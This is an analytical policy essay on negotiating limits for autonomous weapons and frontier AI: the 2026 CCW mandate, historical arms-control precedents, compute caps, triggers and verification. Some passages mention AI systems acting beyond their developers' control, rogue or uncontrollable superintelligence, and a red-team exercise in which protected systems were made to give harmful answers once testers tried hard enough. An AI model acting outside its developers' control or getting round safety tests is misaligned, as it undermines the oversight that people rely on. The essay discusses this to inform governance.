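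National statements show that the opposition was broader than two countries. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. The United States argued for a non-binding text in a paper of 4 November. Türkiye had already rejected a binding instrument. India wanted the group to have enough time to keep deliberating and warned against stigmatising new technology. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it preferred effective rules to legally binding ones, though its position may have changed since. China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

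These governments do not all want the same thing. India and Japan might accept a protocol that the great powers joined, but the obstacles to a CCW treaty go beyond two vetoes.

The word "negotiate" mattered more for what it implied than for what delegations would do. Diplomats had already spent three years bargaining over the text line by line, and nobody objected when In den Bosch told the September meeting that the elements were "the product of sustained negotiation and compromise". But in the CCW, a mandate to negotiate normally means a mandate to write a protocol, and some governments wanted to avoid that implication.

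### Reactions to the mandate

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, defended the result as the best available. The Secretary-General had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026, but In den Bosch already expected in March that this deadline would be missed, according to ThePrint. Governments now had a mandate to write an instrument within two years, and Nakamitsu urged them to make it "the strongest possible" (A News). She was disappointed that they had failed to review the convention while more civilians were dying in wars.

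The ICRC thought the conference had missed an opportunity. It pointed to signs that AI systems can act beyond the control of their developers and users, and repeated its call to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It took some comfort from the number of states that had spoken in favour of negotiations.

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots was harsher. It called the mandate "watered-down", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that armies were already using the technology, according to Yeni Şafak. The coalition also complained that the conference had shut observers out of many discussions, A News reported. Excluding observers makes it harder to embarrass a government for obstructing the talks.

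The United States argued in its November paper that states can revise a non-binding text as technology and military practice change, and can start applying it without waiting for ratification. It also thought that autonomous functions could reduce the risk to civilians if armies used them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

The point about flexibility is reasonable, but the one about speed is less convincing. The blinding laser protocol took less than three years from adoption to entry into force. If the seven states had obtained their protocol in November 2027 and ratification had gone at the same pace, it would have bound its first members in the late summer of 2030. The American plan would have produced its first version about eight months earlier, at the end of 2029. A protocol, however, would bind only the states that joined.

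Russia went further than the United States in rejecting common rules. Its delegate agreed that humans must control these weapons, but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. An instrument written on that basis could require control in principle while leaving every army free to decide that its current practice is sufficient. The delegate also saw large humanitarian advantages in the weapons.

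### What the mandate requires

The mandate's deadline is for a report, which the group must adopt by consensus, so any one state can keep out a recommendation for a binding protocol. The parties could then receive a text in 2028 with no agreed view on its status and still have met their deadline. A duty to conclude an agreement, or at least to seek to conclude one, would have set a standard they could fail to meet.

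The mandate also does not call for restraint in the meantime. Governments can design, test, buy and use autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028 as they could before, within existing law. Satellites cannot count autonomous weapons as they counted missile launchers under the 1972 freeze, and a permitted weapon may differ from a prohibited one only in a software setting. An interim limit might still have covered a narrower category, such as weapons designed to target people.

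A trigger would have been easier to write, because the September 2026 definition depends on what a system can do. The parties could have agreed, for example, to meet within 60 days of a credible report that someone had used an autonomous weapon against people. But they would probably have argued about whether the trigger had been met, as the superpowers did over space lasers, and some would say it already had been.

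The mandate would probably also fail the test that the International Court of Justice applied in Bolivia's case against Chile, so no court is likely to enforce it.

The mandate does go further than the 2023 one. The group now has to produce an instrument instead of a list of elements, and it has an agreed definition to start from. If Washington or Moscow changes its position on autonomous weapons, a finished text would save time, as the chemical weapons draft did once Moscow accepted inspections, but it would not restrain anyone before then.

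### What armies bought in the meantime

Some states wanted autonomous weapons before the talks began. Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives onto any radar it detects, dates from the 1990s, and Israel has exported it to several countries. The Harpy appears to fit the definition the experts agreed in 2026. By contrast, neither superpower had a programme to give up under the seabed treaty.

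Development continued throughout the talks. In March 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, against retreating fighters the year before, and that its makers had programmed it to attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not establish that it had actually done so on that occasion. In August 2023, three months before the CCW agreed its mandate on "elements", the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. In June 2025 it asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for the following fiscal year. (Ten days of expert meetings in Geneva cost about $349,000.)

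The war in Ukraine created the strongest pressure to develop autonomous weapons. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators, so a drone is far more useful if it can finish an attack by itself. In July 2025 the American-German company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine, under a Pentagon contract, with 33,000 guidance kits that let drones do this. By March 2026 armies had also used partly autonomous, AI-assisted weapons in Gaza, Sudan and Iran.

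Many "autonomous" systems in budgets are unarmed, and much of the technology in Ukraine falls outside the September definition because an operator picks the target before the drone takes over. A News notes that public information often does not show how far humans were involved in a particular attack. The figures show that governments were investing heavily in the technology, but not how many weapons would break a future ban.

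It is even harder to find a programme that anyone slowed because of the talks. Replicator missed its target, but by most accounts because of production and software problems. The clearest American restraint is a 2012 Pentagon directive that requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before the services develop or field them, and it came two years before the CCW's first meeting on such weapons. So far the talks look like postponement, and the 2026 mandate extends them by two years.

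Japan has stated that it does not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate without any human involvement. A defender of the talks could cite this as evidence that they have at least made governments explain themselves. The statement may be sincere, and the talks may have encouraged it. But a government gives up little by making such a statement if it never planned to build the weapon, and Japan's statement leaves it free to develop weapons with some human involvement.

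### The ban on blinding lasers

The parties to the CCW have banned a new weapon before, and they did it quickly, without having earlier promised to negotiate a ban. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Sweden and the ICRC argued against lasers that blind soldiers. The parties then took up a draft while preparing for the convention's first review conference, whose main subject was landmines, and adopted it as a protocol in Vienna in October 1995.

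Unlike nuclear weapons on the seabed, blinding lasers had buyers and sellers. The US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that was meant for use against enemy optical sights but could also have blinded anyone looking through them. In 1995, a Chinese company was advertising at arms fairs a portable laser for use against eyes. The United States had resisted a ban for years. In September 1995, under pressure from Congress, campaigners and veterans' groups, Defense Secretary William Perry announced a policy against lasers designed to blind people permanently. The army cancelled its rifle laser the following month.

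This is better evidence of restraint than most preventive bans offer, because a funded programme ended within weeks of the treaty. However, the protocol followed from an earlier change in Washington's policy, after which the consensus rule was no longer an obstacle. The protocol had 111 parties in May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞. It bans using and transferring the weapons but not producing them, and allows lasers that blind someone by accident.

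Like the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be narrow, since armies could still use the technology against missiles, radars and tanks. But armies would have to give up more, because attacking infantry is one of the main uses of drones in Ukraine, whereas few commanders in 1995 thought they needed to blind enemy infantry.

### Leaving the consensus rule behind

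At the CCW's review conference in November 2006, about two dozen states wanted to negotiate limits on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. The parties agreed only on further expert discussion. As the conference ended, Norway announced that it would start its own talks.

In February 2007, 46 governments met in Oslo and agreed to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. They invited every state willing to accept that aim and gave none of them a veto. Further meetings followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. In May 2008, 15 months after the Oslo meeting, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin.

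The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Russia has used cluster munitions heavily in Ukraine since 2022. Ukraine has used them too, and the United States began sending it some of its own in 2023. Lithuania left the convention in 2025 because it feared a Russian attack. Still, 112 states were parties in 2026, according to the convention's *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026). By the end of 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million munitions. The treaty restrained the states that joined much more than it restrained the others.

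The CCW also kept working on cluster munitions. In November 2007, with the Oslo process under way, its parties gave their experts a mandate that did include the word "negotiate". Four years later the experts had a draft protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. The United States supported it and said it would have had to stop using more than two million of its own. But about 50 states, most of which had signed the stronger convention, rejected the draft because it would have given newer cluster munitions legal approval. The talks ended without a protocol in November 2011.

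This suggests that both sides at the 2026 review conference overrated the word "negotiate". The cluster munition experts had a mandate to negotiate and the CCW still produced nothing, while the blinding laser ban came from preparatory work for a conference on a different subject. The case also shows that leaving the CCW to make a separate treaty can make a weaker agreement with the major powers harder to reach, because the treaty's members do not want to endorse less than they have already accepted.

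There are two obvious ways to try the same approach with autonomous weapons. The General Assembly can start negotiations by majority vote, or a majority of the parties to the CCW can use Article 8 to require the UN to convene a conference on a new protocol. In an August briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026) presented Article 8 as an option if consensus failed, and Panama mentioned it in September. Such a conference would still have to decide whether to adopt a protocol without consensus, which the CCW has never done.

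South Africa wants negotiations but has warned against moving them out of the CCW, because the CCW brings together states with very different military capabilities. 日本時事新聞 argues more bluntly, from Japan's position, that a protocol without North Korea, Russia and China would limit Japan's weapons but not those of its neighbours. North Korea and Russia voted against even the October resolution, and China abstained.

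The strength of this objection depends on what the ban covers. A state under threat gives up little by renouncing weapons whose behaviour its own officers cannot predict, even if its neighbours keep them, but it gives up much more by renouncing effective weapons against infantry. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore probably attract more states with threatened borders if it were narrow, but campaigners would have little reason to leave the CCW for a narrow treaty.

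The mandate also makes it harder for states to justify leaving the CCW talks before 2028. In 2006 the CCW offered supporters of a cluster munitions treaty so little that Norway could easily justify walking out. In 2026 it offered a draft, a timetable and the possibility of a binding protocol, enough for a cautious government to argue that the experts should be allowed to finish. This helps governments that oppose a treaty, even if they always negotiate in good faith, because most of the states that might have written one without them have a reason to stay for two more years in a forum where any party can block it.

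## Frontier AI: what a promise to negotiate would have to contain

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, is harder to put into a treaty than the weapons the CCW's experts discuss, because private companies build it, mostly for civilian customers, and the same system can write software, help a chemist or plan a cyberattack. Governments and companies have made promises about it since 2024, and the deadlines for some have already passed.

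### What Seoul promised and Paris delivered

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union promised to develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the next summit. A threshold is a level of capability at which a system becomes too dangerous to build or release without stronger safeguards, for example because it could help someone make a biological weapon. Sixteen companies also each promised to publish its own thresholds by the same date, and not to develop or deploy a system if it could not keep the risks below them.

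The governments' promise had a subject and a deadline, which is more than the promise in the seabed treaty had. But when they met in Paris in February 2025, they had no common thresholds to adopt. The summit's declaration was about inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, declined to sign it, and so did the United States. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, did not produce common thresholds either.

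The companies did better than the governments. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published safety frameworks in the week or so before Paris, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. METR, an American group that tests AI systems, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025, ten of them from the original 16. The governments needed agreement among 28 parties, while each company could write its own framework, choose thresholds that suited it and change them whenever it liked.

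### Anthropic's promise to itself

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had made a stricter promise before Seoul. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted AI systems into numbered safety levels, much like the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company had not yet worked out what the higher levels would require, so it promised to define the tests for level four before it trained any level-three model. It also promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In effect, it promised to set limits later, with a trigger for setting them and an interim limit until then.

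In October 2024, before the schedule fell due, Anthropic replaced it with a promise to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, on the grounds that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in distinct levels. Seven months later, it released its first model with level-three protections.

Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted until February 2026, when a new version of its policy removed it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It now publishes safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

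The promise had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic adopted the level-three protections before it was certain that the model needed them, which took effort and made its service somewhat less convenient for customers. But one company's pause does not stop the others, so a developer, like the small country in the earlier worked example, has little reason to hold back alone.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that, at the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said they favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

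### The US–China dialogue

Such an agreement would need the United States and China, where companies do most frontier development. President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and China then confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). It would be the first such dialogue under the Trump administration, as the Washington Examiner noted in *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

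A White House fact sheet on the September summit in Washington, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. The dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and the next exchange was due by November. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

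This is weaker than the Washington Naval Treaty's duty to hold a conference, because that conference at least had to consider changes to existing limits. Two governments can exchange views for decades without proposing a limit. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump also ruled out a limit at the time, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year.

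Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific about the dialogue on 10 November, when he said he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) announced that they would map out an "action plan" for the whole relationship rather than for AI alone. China's foreign ministry gave no details or timeline. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

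The day after the meeting, Bessent described something closer to a limit. He told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, and the Chinese account did not mention limits on military systems.

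It is also unclear what the understanding would require. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, asks whether a human would have to confirm every strike or only approve the operation as a whole. Under the looser reading, an army could launch a campaign on a general's order and leave each attack to software. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In the closest precedent, which is narrower but clearer, President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

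In the published US–China texts, the two governments promise to talk about AI, but not to limit it or to negotiate limits. Meanwhile, the competition has continued. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a new American rule restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day the presidents met. In the same article, Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, argues that China's goal in the year's summits was to "keep talking". If he is right, the talks are useful to Beijing for their side effects, in Iklé's terms, although Kuo was discussing the whole relationship, not AI in particular.

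The dialogue could still be useful if there is enough time. Governments that have already compared their testing methods can write a limit based on test results faster, just as the trial inspections of the late 1980s helped the chemical weapons negotiators.

### Two years of talks, six doublings

The usual measure of AI progress here is the length of task that a system can complete in half of its attempts, counted in the time a skilled human would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months. At that rate, task length would double six times in a two-year negotiation, the duration of the CCW's new mandate, and systems at the end could handle tasks about 64 times as long as those at the start.

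The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR has published one estimate for 2019–2025 and a much shorter one, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), for the period since 2024.

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR, 2019–2025) | 3.4 | 11 times |
| 4 months (Anthropic, June 2026) | 6 | 64 times |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 8.2 | About 300 times |

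Suppose the talks open when the best systems can do a task that takes a person 16 hours, or two working days. A 64-fold increase would bring that to 1,024 hours, about six months of full-time work. This is an extrapolation, and the starting point is uncertain because METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The trend could also slow if money, chips or electricity run short.

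Task length also does not measure military power. The tasks are mostly software and research problems, and an army's strength also depends on its weapons, supplies and training. A system that can handle tasks 64 times as long is not 64 times as dangerous, and nobody has a good way to convert task length into danger. But the figure suggests that a description of "the most capable systems" written at the first session would be badly out of date by the last.

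The United States and the Soviet Union took about two and a half years to negotiate the 1972 missile freeze. Both built more missiles during the talks, but of kinds the negotiators already understood. Negotiators of an AI agreement would have to keep revising their definitions as well as their numerical limits.

Governments would learn more about AI by waiting two years, but AI is developing so quickly that much of that knowledge would be about systems that had since become obsolete. This speed is also an argument against writing a detailed permanent rule today.

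### Limits first, conditions later

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, calls for building the tools to slow AI development before anyone decides whether to use them. A government that is unsure about the danger can agree to that more easily than to a pause. It is still a promise to decide later, but the work done in the meantime would produce things a later agreement needs, such as chip records or tested inspection methods.

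Two proposals go further and would impose limits at the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that believes superintelligence (AI far better than humans at every mental task) is likely to cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition and govern it through an executive council.

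The draft limits the computation used to train a model. Anyone could train with up to 10^22 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and larger ones would be illegal. The upper limit is severe, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much. Developers could keep using existing models but could not train another with that much computation. The halt might last decades.

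To enforce the cap, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. A rough calculation supports this limit. If each chip does 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them need about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations, but four years to reach 10^24. The limit would therefore let a small laboratory do modest research unobserved but make an illegal run too slow to be worth trying.

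Scher and colleagues acknowledge large drawbacks, including that the United States would lose its lead and that useful AI would go unbuilt. They also acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign.

Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, starts from a similar cap but concentrates on how it should end. None of the earlier agreements he examined, including the NPT, the ABM Treaty and the Paris climate agreement, set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most dealt only with states that wanted to leave. For AI, he recommends five years of limits, during which a new organisation would draft conditions for relaxing them. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society, and the parties would have to accept them. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end.

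Finke's model is the Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer, in which states committed themselves to research and left restrictions for later. Few promises of this kind have turned out as well, since the Montreal Protocol followed in 1987 with binding cuts. But scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica in the same period, and industry could develop substitutes for the harmful chemicals. Ozone loss was also slow enough that two years without limits did little damage. Finke thinks AI is developing too fast for such a delay, so he would put restrictions first and still hold talks later.

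Under Finke's plan, the cap applies from the first day, and the talks are about when to raise it. The government that most wants to build therefore needs the talks to succeed, whereas it would usually gain from delay. Agreed Statement D did something similar for new kinds of missile defence.

But the reversal is incomplete, because Finke's limits end after five years unless the parties agree to continue them. In the fifth year, an impatient government can refuse to agree and wait for the limits to lapse. Finke warns that developers who expect a cap to lapse could use the time to prepare for a surge. They might buy chips and build data centres, much as France and China completed their last nuclear tests before the 1996 ban.

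An open-ended cap would avoid both problems, but some governments might refuse to join, as several did with the 1907 balloon ban. A compromise would be to let a large majority that includes both the United States and China raise the cap. Finke suggests a similar rule, in which agreement among a chosen group of signatories would be enough.

### Triggers that others could observe

Governments that will not accept limits now might accept a duty to negotiate, or to pause, when a specified event occurs. Others besides the government that caused the event would need to be able to detect it.

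Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is the easiest trigger for negotiations to observe in advance. A developer knows the size of a large training run before starting it, and needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. The European Union already presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, and a California law of 2025 applies to models trained with more than 10^26. A trigger based on the planned size of a run would avoid the weakness of Agreed Statement D, which applied only once a government had "created" a new system.

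Compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, and it becomes a worse guide over time. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued through Finke's five years, a training run at the cap at the end of the period would match one that needed about 180 times as much compute at the start. As under the 1972 missile freeze, growth would shift to what the cap leaves out, which here means better methods and data.

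Scher and colleagues accept this and would also restrict some research, using interviews and whistleblowers to help detect violations. Limits on research are much harder to verify than limits on chips, because an idea for a better training method fits in a few pages of notes. Many researchers would also regard a ban on developing such ideas as a serious intrusion.

Test results are closer to the real concern. A treaty could require talks once a system can, for instance, carry out a serious cyberattack without help. But by then the system exists, and its developer usually knows what it can do before anyone else does. A system can also pass a safety test because the testers didn't try hard enough to make it fail. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected system, and none succeeded on all ten questions. When the developers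 opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

The test also has to work at the level that triggers talks. A rule that starts talks when AI can do a 200-hour task would be useless with METR's present tasks, because nobody could reliably tell whether a system had reached that level. Governments would have to pay for harder tests in advance.

Incidents need the least inspection, since the victims can report them. They are also common. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them caused by malicious actors. A treaty would therefore need to count only serious incidents, such as those involving deaths, very large losses, or a system that acted outside its developer's control. Even then, someone might stage an incident to force a pause, and it can be hard to tell whether the system, its user or its maker was responsible.

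The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September is the closest existing place for such a trigger. For example, they could add a duty to meet within 30 days of a serious report, and a promise that neither country would allow a training run larger than any before it until the talks had lasted six months. If the freeze started only when a government reported on its own systems, each government would have a strong reason not to report. It would be better to let either side's report start the freeze, including a report about the other's systems, with a quick technical review to discourage false alarms.

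### Who would check, and who would obey

The two powers would probably not trust an international agency to do all the checking. Scher and colleagues' draft gives special weight to each power's own efforts, including intelligence gathering, alongside inspections. Such checking is plausible for compute because very few companies make advanced AI chips, so sales records show where most of the chips went, and large data centres are hard to hide from satellites.

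Checking test results is more sensitive, because an inspector who can thoroughly test another country's best model also learns how good it is. Governments could instead agree on a common test, run it at home and show one another evidence of the results. The exchange on testing that Bessent described would help them agree on a test, but it would not stop a government from testing a weaker model than the one it keeps in reserve.

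A treaty on AI would bind states, but companies do nearly all the training. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty addresses a similar problem by making each state responsible for what its private companies do in space and requiring it to authorise and supervise them. An AI treaty could likewise oblige governments to license large training runs and punish anyone who starts one without a licence. It would also have to cover data centres abroad, or developers could rent chips in a country that had not joined.

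The United States has so far relied on a voluntary accord with six companies: Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI. They have agreed to appoint internal teams and outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to set minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027, according to *EUA* (2026) in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco. Like the Seoul commitments, the accord is a promise to write rules later, and the companies will write the standards they must follow, but the short deadlines make failure easy to notice.

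California's 2025 law goes further, requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A treaty could build on duties like these, but only the federal government could commit the country to one. It clearly has some of the means. The chip rule of November 2026 restricts even remote access to advanced processors, which shows that Washington is willing to control who uses them when the user is Chinese. The politics of controlling American users are different. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reported.

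### Does a pause help whoever cheats?

The most common objection to any interim limit is that dishonest countries would continue while honest ones stopped. This objection is serious for AI because a training run produces no explosion that instruments can detect from a distance. The leader's margin is also small. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and Finke uses a lead of about seven months. Trump's estimate of a year or more would leave a larger margin, but he also used it as a reason not to cooperate.

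Part of this objection applies only to pausing alone, which neither proposal recommends. The risk in a mutual pause depends on how much a cheat could gain before others noticed. On the same assumptions as before, a secret site with 1,000 H100 chips, worth about $31 million at the 2025 price, could break the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 operations in just over three weeks. But the resulting model would only be in the same class as some that companies had already released in 2025. A run of 10^27 operations would take the same site 63 years. Finishing it in six months would require about 127,000 chips, which would cost some $4 billion and use as much electricity as a small city.

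A party could therefore cheat easily on a small scale without gaining much, but it would struggle to hide cheating large enough to matter. This argument works well for a cap on the largest runs but is less convincing for a cap as low as 10^24, which the parties would have to police down to sites of a few dozen chips.

The answer also gets weaker each year. If the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, the figure of 127,000 chips falls to about 16,000 after two years and 700 after five. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such advances could undermine their plan. A country with its own chip factories could also divert part of their output before the tracking began.

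Finke proposes a different protection, a right to leave at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. He has in mind a country outside the treaty that suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could resume training before the newcomer had finished building. The right to leave makes joining less risky, but it also makes the agreement easier to abandon. Finke would leave it out if every important country had joined.

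Supporters of a pause can also reply that if the main danger is that nobody can control a superintelligence, a country that builds one in secret gains nothing, because it would be among the victims. Governments that believed this would have much less reason to cheat. But a government that doubts the danger, or thinks its own engineers can manage it, would still expect to gain from building one. In Shenzhen, Trump described the technology as "almost completely good".

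Even if every country complied fully, a common cap would stop the leading country while letting the one behind improve until it reached the same level. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would be giving up its lead in exchange for more safety. That lead is also at risk without a treaty, since rivals have stayed within months of the best American models and may learn from each one released. Whether the trade is worth making depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is, and experts disagree widely about that.
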